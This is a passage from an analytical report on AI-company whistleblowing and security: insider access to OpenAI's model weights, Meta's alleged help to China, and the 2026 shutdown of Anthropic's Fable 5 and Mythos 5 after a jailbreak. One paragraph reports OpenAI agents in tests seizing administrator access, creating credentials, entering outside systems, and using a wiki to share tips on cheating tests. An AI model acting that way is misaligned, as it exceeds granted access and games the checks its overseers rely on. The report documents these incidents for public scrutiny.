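Saunders had worked at OpenAI for three years, most recently on the same superalignment team, and resigned in February 2024. He signed the "Right to Warn" letter that June. On 17 September he testified before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) lists three other witnesses: Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member; Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google; and David Evan Harris, who had worked at Meta.

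In written testimony, William Saunders told senators that OpenAI had not prioritized internal security, despite what it said in public (Saunders, 2024). He said there were long periods when weaknesses would have allowed him or hundreds of other engineers to "bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced AI systems including GPT-4".

Saunders's claim is more specific than Aschenbrenner's because it identifies who could have taken the models. But he did not say that anyone had stolen GPT-4, and no public evidence suggests that anyone did. He gave no dates, attached no security records and did not say whether OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses by the time he left. There are good reasons not to publish such details, but nobody outside OpenAI can test the claim without them.

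Saunders was under oath, and a false statement to Congress can be a crime, which gives his claim some weight. Other insiders also complained about security. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he listed it among the subjects that deserved much more of the company's attention. But Leike had managed Saunders and led the team Aschenbrenner worked on, so the three may have formed their opinion together, and none of them worked mainly on security. Their agreement makes it more likely that OpenAI had a problem, but I would want confirmation from a security engineer or an auditor before believing a figure like "hundreds".

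According to the hearing record in Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024), Saunders attributed the weak security to an OpenAI goal called "maintaining research velocity". He said the company was reluctant to adopt more secure systems if they made extra work for researchers or slowed them down.

### Why insiders are a separate risk

An outside hacker who wants a model's weights has to break into the company's network, find the weights and copy out a very large amount of data without being noticed. The 2023 hacker apparently got no further than the messages. An engineer already has a valid account on the network, knows where the company keeps its files and often has a legitimate reason to open them, so better defences against outsiders do little to prevent theft by an engineer. Such a theft is also hard to detect by looking for unusual activity, because moving models between machines can be part of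 the job.

A company can reduce the risk by giving fewer people access to the weights, requiring a second person's approval and limiting how much data can leave its systems. It can also log access and prevent the people logged from altering the records. Most of these measures slow researchers down, so a company that puts speed first may postpone them.

If several hundred people can take a model, one person with large debts, a grudge or relatives whom a foreign government can threaten is enough to put it at risk, even if the rest of the staff are loyal. Weak internal controls also help outsiders, because a hacker who steals one engineer's login can reach everything that engineer can.

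OpenAI's security controls have to apply to all staff rather than screen them by nationality, because citizens can be spies too. The Times noted that federal and California law forbid OpenAI to exclude people on that basis, and policy researchers have warned that barring foreign talent could seriously slow American AI development. Matt Knight, then OpenAI's head of security, said the company needed the best people and had to work out how to handle the risks that came with them.

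Saunders warned the senators that a foreign government might steal an advanced American system before its developer understood that it was dangerous. The two countries might then end up in a standoff, each afraid of how the other would use the system. He concluded that a country cannot keep a lead in AI without being very careful about security. The narrower point, that a lead is worth less if a rival can copy the model, does not depend on the standoff scenario.

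### Toner on internal oversight

Toner sat on OpenAI's nonprofit board from 2021 until November 2023, when she voted to remove Altman and lost her seat after he returned. She is therefore not a neutral witness, but she had seen the company's oversight firsthand. Toner (2024) told the subcommittee in *Written testimony of Helen Toner* that the experience had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line".

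When Blumenthal asked Toner what she had in mind, she chose incidents that the press had already reported because she still had confidentiality obligations. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint deployment safety board to approve launches that used OpenAI's models. In the board's early days, she said, Microsoft released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without its approval. She also mentioned the employees' complaints about safety work on GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched a day before a Google event that OpenAI knew might upstage the launch.

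These examples support Saunders's explanation more than his specific claim. In both, a safeguard gave way when it threatened to delay something the company wanted, but neither involved theft. Toner was careful not to accuse OpenAI of simply lying. When Senator Josh Hawley read out Altman's earlier assurances to Congress about testing and safety, she replied that one could accurately describe the company's activities that way. She worried about how much testing and safety work was enough and who decided.

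She asked Congress to support independent audits, which let a company show confidential information to a few vetted outsiders without publishing it. Audits would suit disputes like the one over Saunders's claim, because an auditor could test whether an ordinary engineer can get at the weights, then report the result without revealing the method. Toner and Saunders both asked for legal protection for whistleblowers who report dangers that break no law. Saunders also wanted a contact point in government, staffed by people who could understand a technical warning and act on it.

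### What OpenAI changed

In June 2024 OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, to its board and its new Safety and Security Committee. According to Fortune (2024), the company said he would help protect it from "increasingly sophisticated bad actors". The appointment came after Aschenbrenner's dismissal but before the Times article and the Senate hearing. The board now had a member who could judge a memo like Aschenbrenner's, but the appointment did not by itself change what an engineer could access. Knight maintained that OpenAI had started investing in security years before ChatGPT.

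In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had restricted which employees could see sensitive algorithms and new products, moved some of its technology to computers without an internet connection, and required approval for outside connections. These measures address the kind of weakness that Saunders described, but they do not prove that he was right about 2023. The newspaper linked them to OpenAI's suspicion that the Chinese company DeepSeek had copied its models.

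In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's security failed in a way that none of the three disclosures had described. During cybersecurity tests, the company's AI agents gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud infrastructure and reached credentials for several internal systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Another internal model created a new administrator credential from material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI acknowledged that its models had also accessed the internet and entered other organisations' systems. It said the models were operating under reduced safeguards and, as Axios reported, trying to complete the tests.

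This episode makes internal access controls more important, because an agent that works on the company's own systems is already inside the outer defences, as an engineer is. It does not establish what human engineers could do three years earlier.

OpenAI was more open this time than in 2023, when it had not told the FBI. It brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, and published a technical report. But it would have struggled to keep the incident secret, because its models had entered other organisations' systems. In another incident that became public in 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a wiki and used it to share tips on cheating in the company's tests. OpenAI argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing incidents in which models behave in unintended ways. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI did not say in its statement what it had known about the wiki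 or when it had found out.

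## Sarah Wynn-Williams's testimony on Meta and China, 2025

In April 2025 Sarah Wynn-Williams told the Senate under oath that Meta, which owns Facebook and develops the Llama models, had voluntarily helped China. Her allegation differed from the concern of the OpenAI insiders, who worried that China might steal American AI. Four weeks before she testified, an arbitrator had ordered her to stop criticising Meta. The company says her testimony was full of false claims.

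Wynn-Williams, a former New Zealand diplomat, joined Facebook in July 2011 and became its director of global public policy. According to *Complaint* (Wynn-Williams, 2026), which opened her later lawsuit against Meta, she took temporary charge of the company's China policy in January 2017, and the company fired her on 24 August that year. She says she was fired while gathering evidence that her supervisor, Joel Kaplan, had sexually harassed her. Facebook's investigation had already cleared Kaplan, and Meta spokesman Andy Stone says she was fired for "poor performance and toxic behavior".

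She could therefore have first-hand knowledge of Facebook's plans for China up to 2017. But Meta released the first Llama model in February 2023, more than five years after she left, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek was founded later that year. She spoke about those subjects as an outside commentator, though she had worked on AI policy since leaving Facebook.

### The briefings on AI

China has blocked Facebook since 2009. In her written testimony, Wynn-Williams (2025) describes Project Aldrin, a secret effort to get the company into the country. She told senators that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, led it himself. According to Roll Call's *Whistleblower* (2025), she said he learned Mandarin and travelled to China more than to any other country.

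Wynn-Williams testified that Meta began briefing the Chinese Communist Party on AI and other emerging technologies as early as 2015, with the explicit goal of helping China outcompete American companies. According to Lima-Strong's transcript of the hearing, Senator Chuck Grassley said in his opening statement that Facebook had also briefed the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces. He cited what Wynn-Williams had told his office.

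As evidence of the company's motives, Wynn-Williams quoted an internal document that proposed to help China "increase global influence and promote the China Dream". The line is embarrassing for Meta, but it reads like a sales pitch to a government whose permission the company needed. It does not show what Facebook told officials about AI, and no slides or minutes from the briefings seem to be public. Facebook's AI laboratory published much of its research at the time, so a talk about those papers would have given Beijing little that was not already public, although sharing unpublished methods would have been more serious.

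WORLD's *Congressman demands Zuckerberg testimony after Meta…*, citing NBC News, reports that Stone said the testimony was riddled with false claims and that Meta had been transparent about its past efforts to do business in China. This general denial leaves open whether the briefings took place.

### Llama, DeepSeek and the Chinese military

Wynn-Williams saw a "straight line" from these briefings to reports that China was developing military AI with Llama. She also said that Llama had contributed significantly to Chinese advances such as DeepSeek. Her written testimony includes no documents to support either claim, but other sources provide some evidence that Chinese developers used Llama.

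Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early Llama model into a tool for military intelligence work. Meta replied that its terms of use forbade this. In January 2025 DeepSeek released six small models, two of them based on Llama, that it had made by training existing models on the output of its R1 model. A year earlier its researchers had written that the design of their first large language model largely followed Llama's.

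Llama was clearly of some use to Chinese developers, but how much it mattered is harder to say. DeepSeek trained its main models from scratch and based the other four small models on Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. The straight line from the briefings is the weakest part of the claim, because researchers who wanted to adapt Llama only had to download it, regardless of what Facebook had told officials eight years before its release.

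### Published weights and export law

Even if Llama helped the Chinese military, Meta may not have broken export law by releasing it. Meta put the weights of its Llama models online for download, and BIS's Export Administration Regulations generally do not apply to published technology and software. Under section 734.7, technology and software count as published once they are available to the public without restrictions on their further distribution. The publisher then needs no licence, even if some of the people who download it work for a Chinese military laboratory.

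The short-lived BIS rule of January 2025 on closed models kept this principle and left published weights alone.

The test in section 734.7 is about passing the material on. Llama users must accept a Meta licence that rules out certain uses, including military ones, but it lets them pass the material on if they keep its terms attached. BIS does not appear to have treated the release of Llama as an unlicensed export.

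Direct help is different, because a company that gives a Chinese agency unpublished technology may need a licence. Since 2021, separate rules have also restricted the support Americans can give Chinese military-intelligence bodies, but those rules came years after the briefings that Wynn-Williams described.

An employee in California who reported that a foreign army was using a published model would be describing a danger but probably not a violation of law, so section 1102.5 would be unlikely to protect them. Wynn-Williams's claims that Meta misled its shareholders and Congress fit existing whistleblower laws much better, because lying to either can be illegal.

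### User data

Wynn-Williams testified that executives decided to give the Chinese Communist Party access to user data, including Americans' data. She said she had documents to support this. In her complaint, she quoted one of them, a warning that Facebook employees would be responsible for answering requests for user data "that could lead to death, torture and incarceration".

If the quotation is accurate, Facebook seriously considered handing over data and understood what could follow. The quotation does not establish that Facebook handed any over, and the company never opened its main social network in mainland China. The complaint is inconsistent about whether Facebook provided access to data. One passage refers to Zuckerberg's "readiness" to trade that access for entry to the market, and another says that Facebook provided it. The document she quotes better supports the first version.

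She also said that Meta built a "physical pipeline" between the United States and China despite warnings that Beijing could use it to intercept Americans' messages. She said China has no access to US user data through it because Congress stepped in. Her description fits the Pacific Light Cable Network, an undersea cable that Facebook and Google backed and that was meant to reach Hong Kong. The formal objection came from an executive-branch committee led by the Justice Department, which in June 2020 advised the telecoms regulator to refuse the Hong Kong connection because of the risk of Chinese spying. The companies dropped that part of the plan. The security concern was therefore real, though this does not prove that executives wanted China to have the data.

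Meta has replied that it no longer operates services in China. Wynn-Williams considers this another lie, because Meta's own filings list China as its second-biggest market. The reply and the filings can both be true, because most of that revenue, about $18 billion a year, comes from Chinese businesses that pay to advertise to Facebook and Instagram users in other countries. Meta therefore has a strong financial interest in good relations with China, even without users there.

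Her account of censorship raises a similar problem of evidence. She said that Facebook built censorship tools for China and, at Beijing's demand, deleted the account of a prominent dissident living in the United States. According to the complaint, the dissident was the billionaire Guo Wengui, and Chinese officials had told Facebook that its handling of him would affect whether it could enter China. Facebook said in 2017 that it had blocked Guo for posting other people's personal information. He may well have broken that rule, but Facebook could still have enforced it partly because of pressure from Beijing.

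### The order against her

Wynn-Williams described some of this in *Careless People*, a memoir published in March 2025. Meta relied on the severance agreement she had signed in September 2017 rather than suing for defamation. A defamation suit would have required a court to consider whether the book was true.

In the agreement, she promised not to make "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about the company, its staff, its products or her time there. She also agreed to settle disputes through private arbitration instead of in court. Unlike OpenAI's exit papers, the agreement came with extra money. *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that Meta says she accepted a payout of $780,000. Wynn-Williams says she signed under duress because she needed the health insurance after nearly dying in childbirth the year before, and because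 Facebook would reimburse more than $300,000 in business expenses only if she signed.

Meta filed for emergency relief on 7 March 2025, four days before the book came out in the United States. The arbitrator, Nicholas Gowen, held a hearing that Wynn-Williams did not attend. She says Meta had sent the notice to a defunct email address although the company had a working one for her. On 12 March Gowen ruled that without an order Meta would suffer "immediate and irreparable loss", according to Insurance Journal (2025). He also found that Meta was likely to win its contract claim, according to KQED.

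Gowen's order barred Wynn-Williams from disparaging Meta or promoting the book, and required her to retract earlier criticism as far as she could. The publisher, Macmillan, had never signed the severance agreement, so Gowen could not stop it from selling the book, which became a bestseller.

Stone misleadingly presented the ruling as confirmation that the book was "false and defamatory". The order applied "regardless of whether Ms. Wynn-Williams believes her statements are true or false", and Macmillan told Fortune (2025) that the order made no reference to the claims in the book. Meta had shown that she had probably broken a promise to keep quiet, which true statements could also break.

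### Testimony under a gag order

Wynn-Williams told the senators that the order prohibited her from speaking with members of Congress, but its exact effect was less clear. Gowen refused to lift it on 31 March and, according to her complaint, suggested that she could not have "informal discussions with legislators in the United States and Europe" because the legislators might repeat the book's claims in public. He was apparently distinguishing such talks from formal testimony. She testified nine days later, and Meta declined to tell a reporter whether it would seek sanctions over the testimony.

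A court would probably refuse to enforce a private contract against sworn testimony at a Senate hearing. But congressional investigations also depend heavily on informal contact, in which staff interview witnesses, ask what documents mean and decide what to request next. If a whistleblower can speak only in the hearing room, the committee may not know what to ask.

In the arbitration, Meta is seeking $50,000 from Wynn-Williams for each breach of the non-disparagement clause. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, overstated the threat when he said it applied "every time she mentions Facebook in public", because a neutral mention should not count as a breach. No arbitrator had awarded that sum by the time of her lawsuit. But a critical book contains many sentences that could each count as a breach, so the possible total could frighten almost anyone.

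Two of Meta's earlier public statements complicate its position, and Wynn-Williams says she relied on both when she decided to speak. In 2018 Meta said it would no longer force employees to arbitrate sexual-harassment claims. In 2022 it told shareholders that it did not require staff to sign employment agreements with non-disparagement clauses that would stop them discussing workplace conduct. The statements seem to help her most with the harassment allegations. Dealings with the Chinese government are not obviously "workplace conduct", so a similar promise from another company might not cover a warning about AI.

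### The dispute in 2026

Wynn-Williams kept speaking publicly about AI and digital warfare, and says she avoided mentioning Meta or her book. In March 2026 Meta asked a second arbitrator, who was handling the main case, for sanctions of $1,500 per alleged violation of the order, plus its legal fees and her income from the events. According to her complaint, he said in April that she had probably violated the order if she appeared at an event where she knew or should have known that her presence would encourage book sales.

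In May she sat silently through a panel at the Hay Festival in Wales. The original clause restricted her own comments, but according to PPC Land, Meta had warned in writing beforehand that even her attendance might be a breach. Meta later asked for further sanctions, partly because it considered the other panellists its critics.

Wynn-Williams sued Meta in federal court in California on 25 June, and her law firm, Selendy Gay (2026), asked the court to cancel the interim order. She argued that the order violated her right to free speech, that the severance agreement was invalid, and that a federal law against forced arbitration of sexual-harassment disputes covered her case. Meta told Fortune (2026) that she was trying to use the legal process to sell books.

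The judge ruled against her on 4 September. *Ex-Facebook Exec Must Arbitrate Memoir Publicity Fight* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the judge found she had waived her challenge by taking part "thoroughly" in the arbitration for over a year before suing. She had objected to the arbitration in spring 2025, before the two sides paused it for mediation, so other whistleblowers could also lose a challenge despite objecting early. The ruling did not decide whether her claims about China were true. The arbitrator had scheduled the full hearing for October 2026, but no result appears to be public.

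### What Congress did

Members of both parties took the testimony seriously. Grassley and Hawley promised full investigations. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Ron Johnson had already opened one through another subcommittee and demanded Meta's records on China. The day after the hearing, Hawley asked Zuckerberg to testify at a second one, according to Hawley's office. The second hearing does not appear to have taken place.

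In July 2026 Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg again, this time about Meta's "efforts to destroy Ms. Wynn-Williams with lawfare" (The Daily Signal, *Hawley Investigates Meta’s Treatment of Whistleblower Who Alleged China Ties*, 2026). By then the arbitration had lasted sixteen months. No committee seems to have published findings on the AI briefings or on user data, although senators can demand documents that would help settle both questions.

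Wynn-Williams had also submitted a 78-page report to the SEC and a separate complaint to the Justice Department. The SEC report accused Meta of giving Congress false testimony at least three times. Neither agency has announced any action. Prosecutors would probably be too late to bring charges over testimony from 2017 or 2018, because the usual federal time limit is five years. She first agreed to file the SEC report in April 2024, nearly seven years after she left Facebook, and she says the non-disparagement clause had kept her from speaking out fully in the meantime.

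## Access to Anthropic's Mythos models and the export order of June 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it would give to selected organisations but not to the public. Two weeks later an anonymous source told Bloomberg that outsiders had been using the model since the day of the announcement. In June Anthropic released two successors, one of them to the public. Three days later, after a warning from Amazon, the US government barred foreigners from using either model without a licence, and Anthropic shut both down worldwide.

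### Project Glasswing

Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding software vulnerabilities (flaws that let an attacker enter or disrupt a system) and at writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including one that had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

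These skills help attackers as much as they help the people who repair software, so Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start. Under the project, it gave access to eleven launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. It also offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic said it would not release models of this class to the public until it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

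Anthropic had a commercial interest in making Mythos Preview sound formidable, and Sam Altman of OpenAI called its promotion "fear-based marketing". But some of the evidence for the model's abilities came from outside the company. Anthropic reported on 22 May in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that reviewers, nearly all from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 open-source vulnerabilities that the model rated as high or critical. About 91% were real, and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. The UK's AI Security Institute also found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-step cyberattacks. Despite the model's mistakes, Anthropic had good reason to restrict it.

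### The unauthorised users

Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published on 21 April, reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on 7 April and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on documents and on a person familiar with the matter who, fearing reprisal, asked for anonymity. The group gained access through a contractor's environment. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) states that the group still had access when Bloomberg published, but had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks.

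Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It found no evidence that the activity had spread beyond that environment or affected its own systems, according to eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*. If that is right, the group could send requests to the model but did not obtain its weights, and Anthropic could end the group's use of the model by closing the access. Still, the group had used a restricted model for two weeks, and Anthropic may have learned of it only from the press.

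David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. He also said that if a random forum had got in, China had too, but this was a guess. The incident showed that the controls on access were weak, but it was not evidence that a foreign government had exploited them.

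### The partners' confidentiality terms

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to object to Glasswing's confidentiality terms. According to the letter, Anthropic had required partners to sign an NDA that stopped them from telling other organisations about critical vulnerabilities. Gottheimer argued that a large hospital that used Mythos to find a flaw should be able to warn smaller hospitals with similar software. He added that no frontier AI company should use contracts to impede the disclosure of critical cyber risks, including to the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies. The letter appears in his office's *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026).

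Existing law would not have helped the partners much. Federal trade-secret immunity depends on a suspected violation of law, and a flaw in a hospital's software is usually a mistake rather than a violation.

Anthropic disputed part of Gottheimer's description. *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that "there was never a specific Glasswing NDA". The company said it had built confidentiality protections into its partners' agreements at their request, because they were sharing sensitive findings and feared that attackers would target them. A confidentiality clause in a broader contract can still restrict a partner that wants to warn others as much as a separate NDA would. But the partners' worry was reasonable, because attackers could use the findings to target a company with an unrepaired flaw, such as a bank.

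In the week before 18 May, Anthropic began telling partners that they could generally disclose their involvement and share findings, tools and code at their own discretion. They could share this material with other companies' security teams, industry bodies, regulators, government agencies, open-source maintainers, the media and the public. They still had to follow responsible-disclosure norms, which usually give a software maker time to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it. Gottheimer credited his letter for the change, while Anthropic said it had adapted the terms as the programme matured.

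This permission went further than the whistleblower statutes in one respect, by including the press. It covered what partners found by using the model, but it is less clear that it covered what they learned about the model itself, such as a way around its safeguards, or about Anthropic's security. Amazon, one of the partners, made a discovery of that kind in June.

### From release to shutdown

On 2 June Anthropic announced it was extending Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. It wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had not yet built the highly robust safeguards needed for a general release of Mythos-level capabilities, and that to its knowledge no other developer had either. On the same day the White House issued an executive order setting up a voluntary framework for developers to show their models to the government before release.

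A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic set these to block many harmless requests too, including a lot of legitimate security work, so they did not have to distinguish defence from attack very precisely. This may be how Anthropic reconciled the release with what it had written a week earlier, though an official who had read both announcements could still fairly have asked what had changed.

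Amazon's researchers soon found a jailbreak, a technique that bypasses a model's safeguards, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the jailbreak on a call with White House officials about another matter. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Fortune's account is based on two people familiar with Amazon, so it probably reflects the company's side. The Decoder cites reports that executives of other technology companies also took concerns about Fable to the administration.

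At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could access Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no specific details of the national-security concern.

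### The "is-informed" letter

Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs a licence for particular exports that might not otherwise require one. Unlike a published export rule, which applies to everyone, the letter binds only the company that receives it. Such letters are also quick to issue. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that they do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). No other agency conducted a review before the letter was sent to Anthropic.

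The letter cited two legal powers, described in the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows BIS to require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence bodies in countries such as China and Russia.

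Mayer Brown considered the government's use of these powers unprecedented. Earlier controls had covered a model's weights, but Commerce now seemed to be treating the model itself as controlled technology. The letter also treated remote access as an export, although Anthropic's customers only send requests and receive answers while the model stays on the provider's computers. In opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had advised that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that at least some lawmakers thought it lacked that power. The letter applied to people from every foreign country, including allies, even though the military-intelligence provision is tied to particular countries.

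The letter also applied to foreigners inside the United States, as the rules on deemed exports do, including Anthropic's own foreign-national staff. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, said in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that some of these people had presumably lost access to the model they worked on. He said the Biden administration had generally exempted emerging technologies from deemed-export controls because it worried about the effect on business. Press reports described the order as allowing access only to US citizens, but Mayer Brown used the term "foreign person". If that term had its usual meaning in the deemed-export rules, the order did not apply to employees with green cards.

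For two weeks, Anthropic safety researchers on work visas could not lawfully test the models without a licence. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the order also cut off the UK's AI Security Institute while it was evaluating them. The order was meant to deal with a possible security flaw, but it reduced the number of people who could look for others.

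### How access returned

Anthropic and the government negotiated daily. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter lifting the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign-national employees, and Anthropic's own foreign-national employees (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). The list included more than 100 US institutions, among them government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, and Fable 5 stayed under the original restrictions.

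On 30 June Commerce withdrew the controls on both models. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that the letter relied on Anthropic's commitments to detect and report security risks, work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and disclose malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos. Commerce reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

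Fable returned worldwide on 1 July with a new classifier. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also interrupts harmless coding work more often.

Accounts differ on how fully access to Mythos 5 was restored. S&P Global wrote in July that the government had "partially reversed" the restriction, whereas an update that Anthropic added to its post on 1 July said that access to both models was restored. The post's more precise main text, dated 30 June, said that Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations and was still coordinating with the government over access for the other American and foreign Glasswing partners. So the licence requirement had ended completely, but many partners were still waiting for access. The restored access cannot have been public, because Mythos 5 had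 never been publicly available. By October Anthropic was offering a later version, Mythos 5.1, to security professionals who passed its checks, and was moving Glasswing members into the same scheme.

### Three explanations for the order

The government has not published the evidence behind the order. Semafor reported that suspicion of Chinese access was a factor. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's account on social media on 13 June, and Anthropic published its own account.

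| Account | Why the government acted | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| One unnamed source, in Semafor | Partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos | Whether this happened, who the group was and how it got in |
| David Sacks | A jailbreak defeated Fable's safeguards, and Amodei refused to fix it | What Amodei said, and whether the jailbreak was dangerous |
| Anthropic | The government misunderstood a narrow jailbreak that revealed minor flaws | Whether the government had other evidence |

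Sacks and Anthropic both say the company thought the jailbreak was minor, but they differ over how it responded. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks claimed that Amodei refused to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that the administration then acted "reluctantly". Anthropic did not immediately respond when Semafor asked about this. It did build a fix within three weeks, though the fix made the product more annoying to use.

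Anthropic has the better evidence on how dangerous the jailbreak was. In its first statement, it mentioned only a small number of known, minor vulnerabilities. In a post on 30 June, it disclosed that Fable had also, in one case, produced code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability. But every other model that Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself, though outside security experts had reached a similar view.

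Kessler told the House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. He said such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, however, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Unless CAISI reached that view only after 12 June, it is hard to see why its work would have supported the order.

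The suspicion about China is the most serious of the claims and has the least public evidence. It might explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose users did not need a jailbreak to get past Fable's safeguards, but the two models being the same underneath could explain that equally well. Anthropic also said that the order did not affect its other models, which would include Mythos Preview. If a Chinese group had gained access to Mythos Preview in April, restricting the June models would not have ended that access.

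Semafor later reported a related worry in Washington that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. That complaint would be about Anthropic's choice of partners rather than a break-in. No public evidence has connected the forum users Bloomberg described to China.

### Was any of this whistleblowing?

Bloomberg's source comes closest to being a whistleblower. If the source was a contractor's employee who knew that outsiders were using a restricted model and told a journalist, they would fit the ordinary idea of a whistleblower who goes to the press. A member of the group who described its activities would fit much less well. The source feared reprisal, but either kind of source might.

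The source may have given up some legal protection by going to the press. Using someone else's computer system without permission is often illegal, so an employee in California could have reported it to a manager or the police and relied on section 1102.5.

Amazon's warning belongs with those from customers, rivals and evaluators. Amazon was a Glasswing partner and had tested the model, but it also develops competing models. The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* describes Amazon as Anthropic's largest investor and cloud host. The shutdown therefore hurt a company in which Amazon had a large stake, so simple sabotage is an unlikely explanation. Amazon told Semafor only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details.

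The Amazon researchers who found the jailbreak were not accusing their own employer, so they had little need of protection against retaliation, and Jassy had even less. A government order came about a day after his warning, while Sarah Wynn-Williams's submissions to the SEC and the Justice Department have led to no announced action. The cases are very different, but influence surely mattered, since an engineer at Anthropic with the same evidence would have struggled to reach the Treasury secretary that afternoon.

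No Anthropic employee appears to have reported the jailbreak to a regulator or Congress, or resigned over it. Staff may have raised it internally, which outsiders would not normally hear about. Semafor's source on China disclosed the government's reasons for acting, but it is unclear whether that person had inside knowledge of any wrongdoing at Anthropic.

### The case for the order, and the objections

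The government had some grounds for acting quickly. Anthropic had spent two months warning that models of this class could cause severe harm in the wrong hands. If a trusted company then reports that the safeguards have failed, waiting for a full investigation could allow a cyberattack that cannot be undone, whereas an order can be withdrawn later. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the concern about foreign military intelligence a factual basis. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a clear process set out in statute. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Mythos 5 was also among the models involved in the test incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, which gives some support to caution about that model.

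McGuire, who favours export controls, credited the administration with recognising that powerful AI needs regulation, but called its approach reactive and fairly chaotic. He thought it absurd to keep Canadians from using the model while loopholes, such as sales to Chinese firms' overseas units, let China obtain the chips used to make such models.

The order was also poorly suited to dealing with a jailbreak. An American criminal can use one as easily as a foreign spy can, yet the letter restricted only foreigners. Americans lost access to Fable because Anthropic couldn't tell which of its customers were foreigners. If the main worry was Chinese access to Mythos, controls on foreigners made more sense, but the government would then have had less reason to restrict Fable.

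Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, organised an open letter against the order. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) counted over 40 signatories on 14 June, including security specialists from Nvidia and Sophos, and the number approached 150 within two days. They argued that the order hurt defenders more than attackers. In their view, the jailbreak had only let Fable review code for flaws, which defenders do every day, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi could do the same. SC Media quotes them as calling Mythos-class models "quite good" at this work but "not uniquely good".

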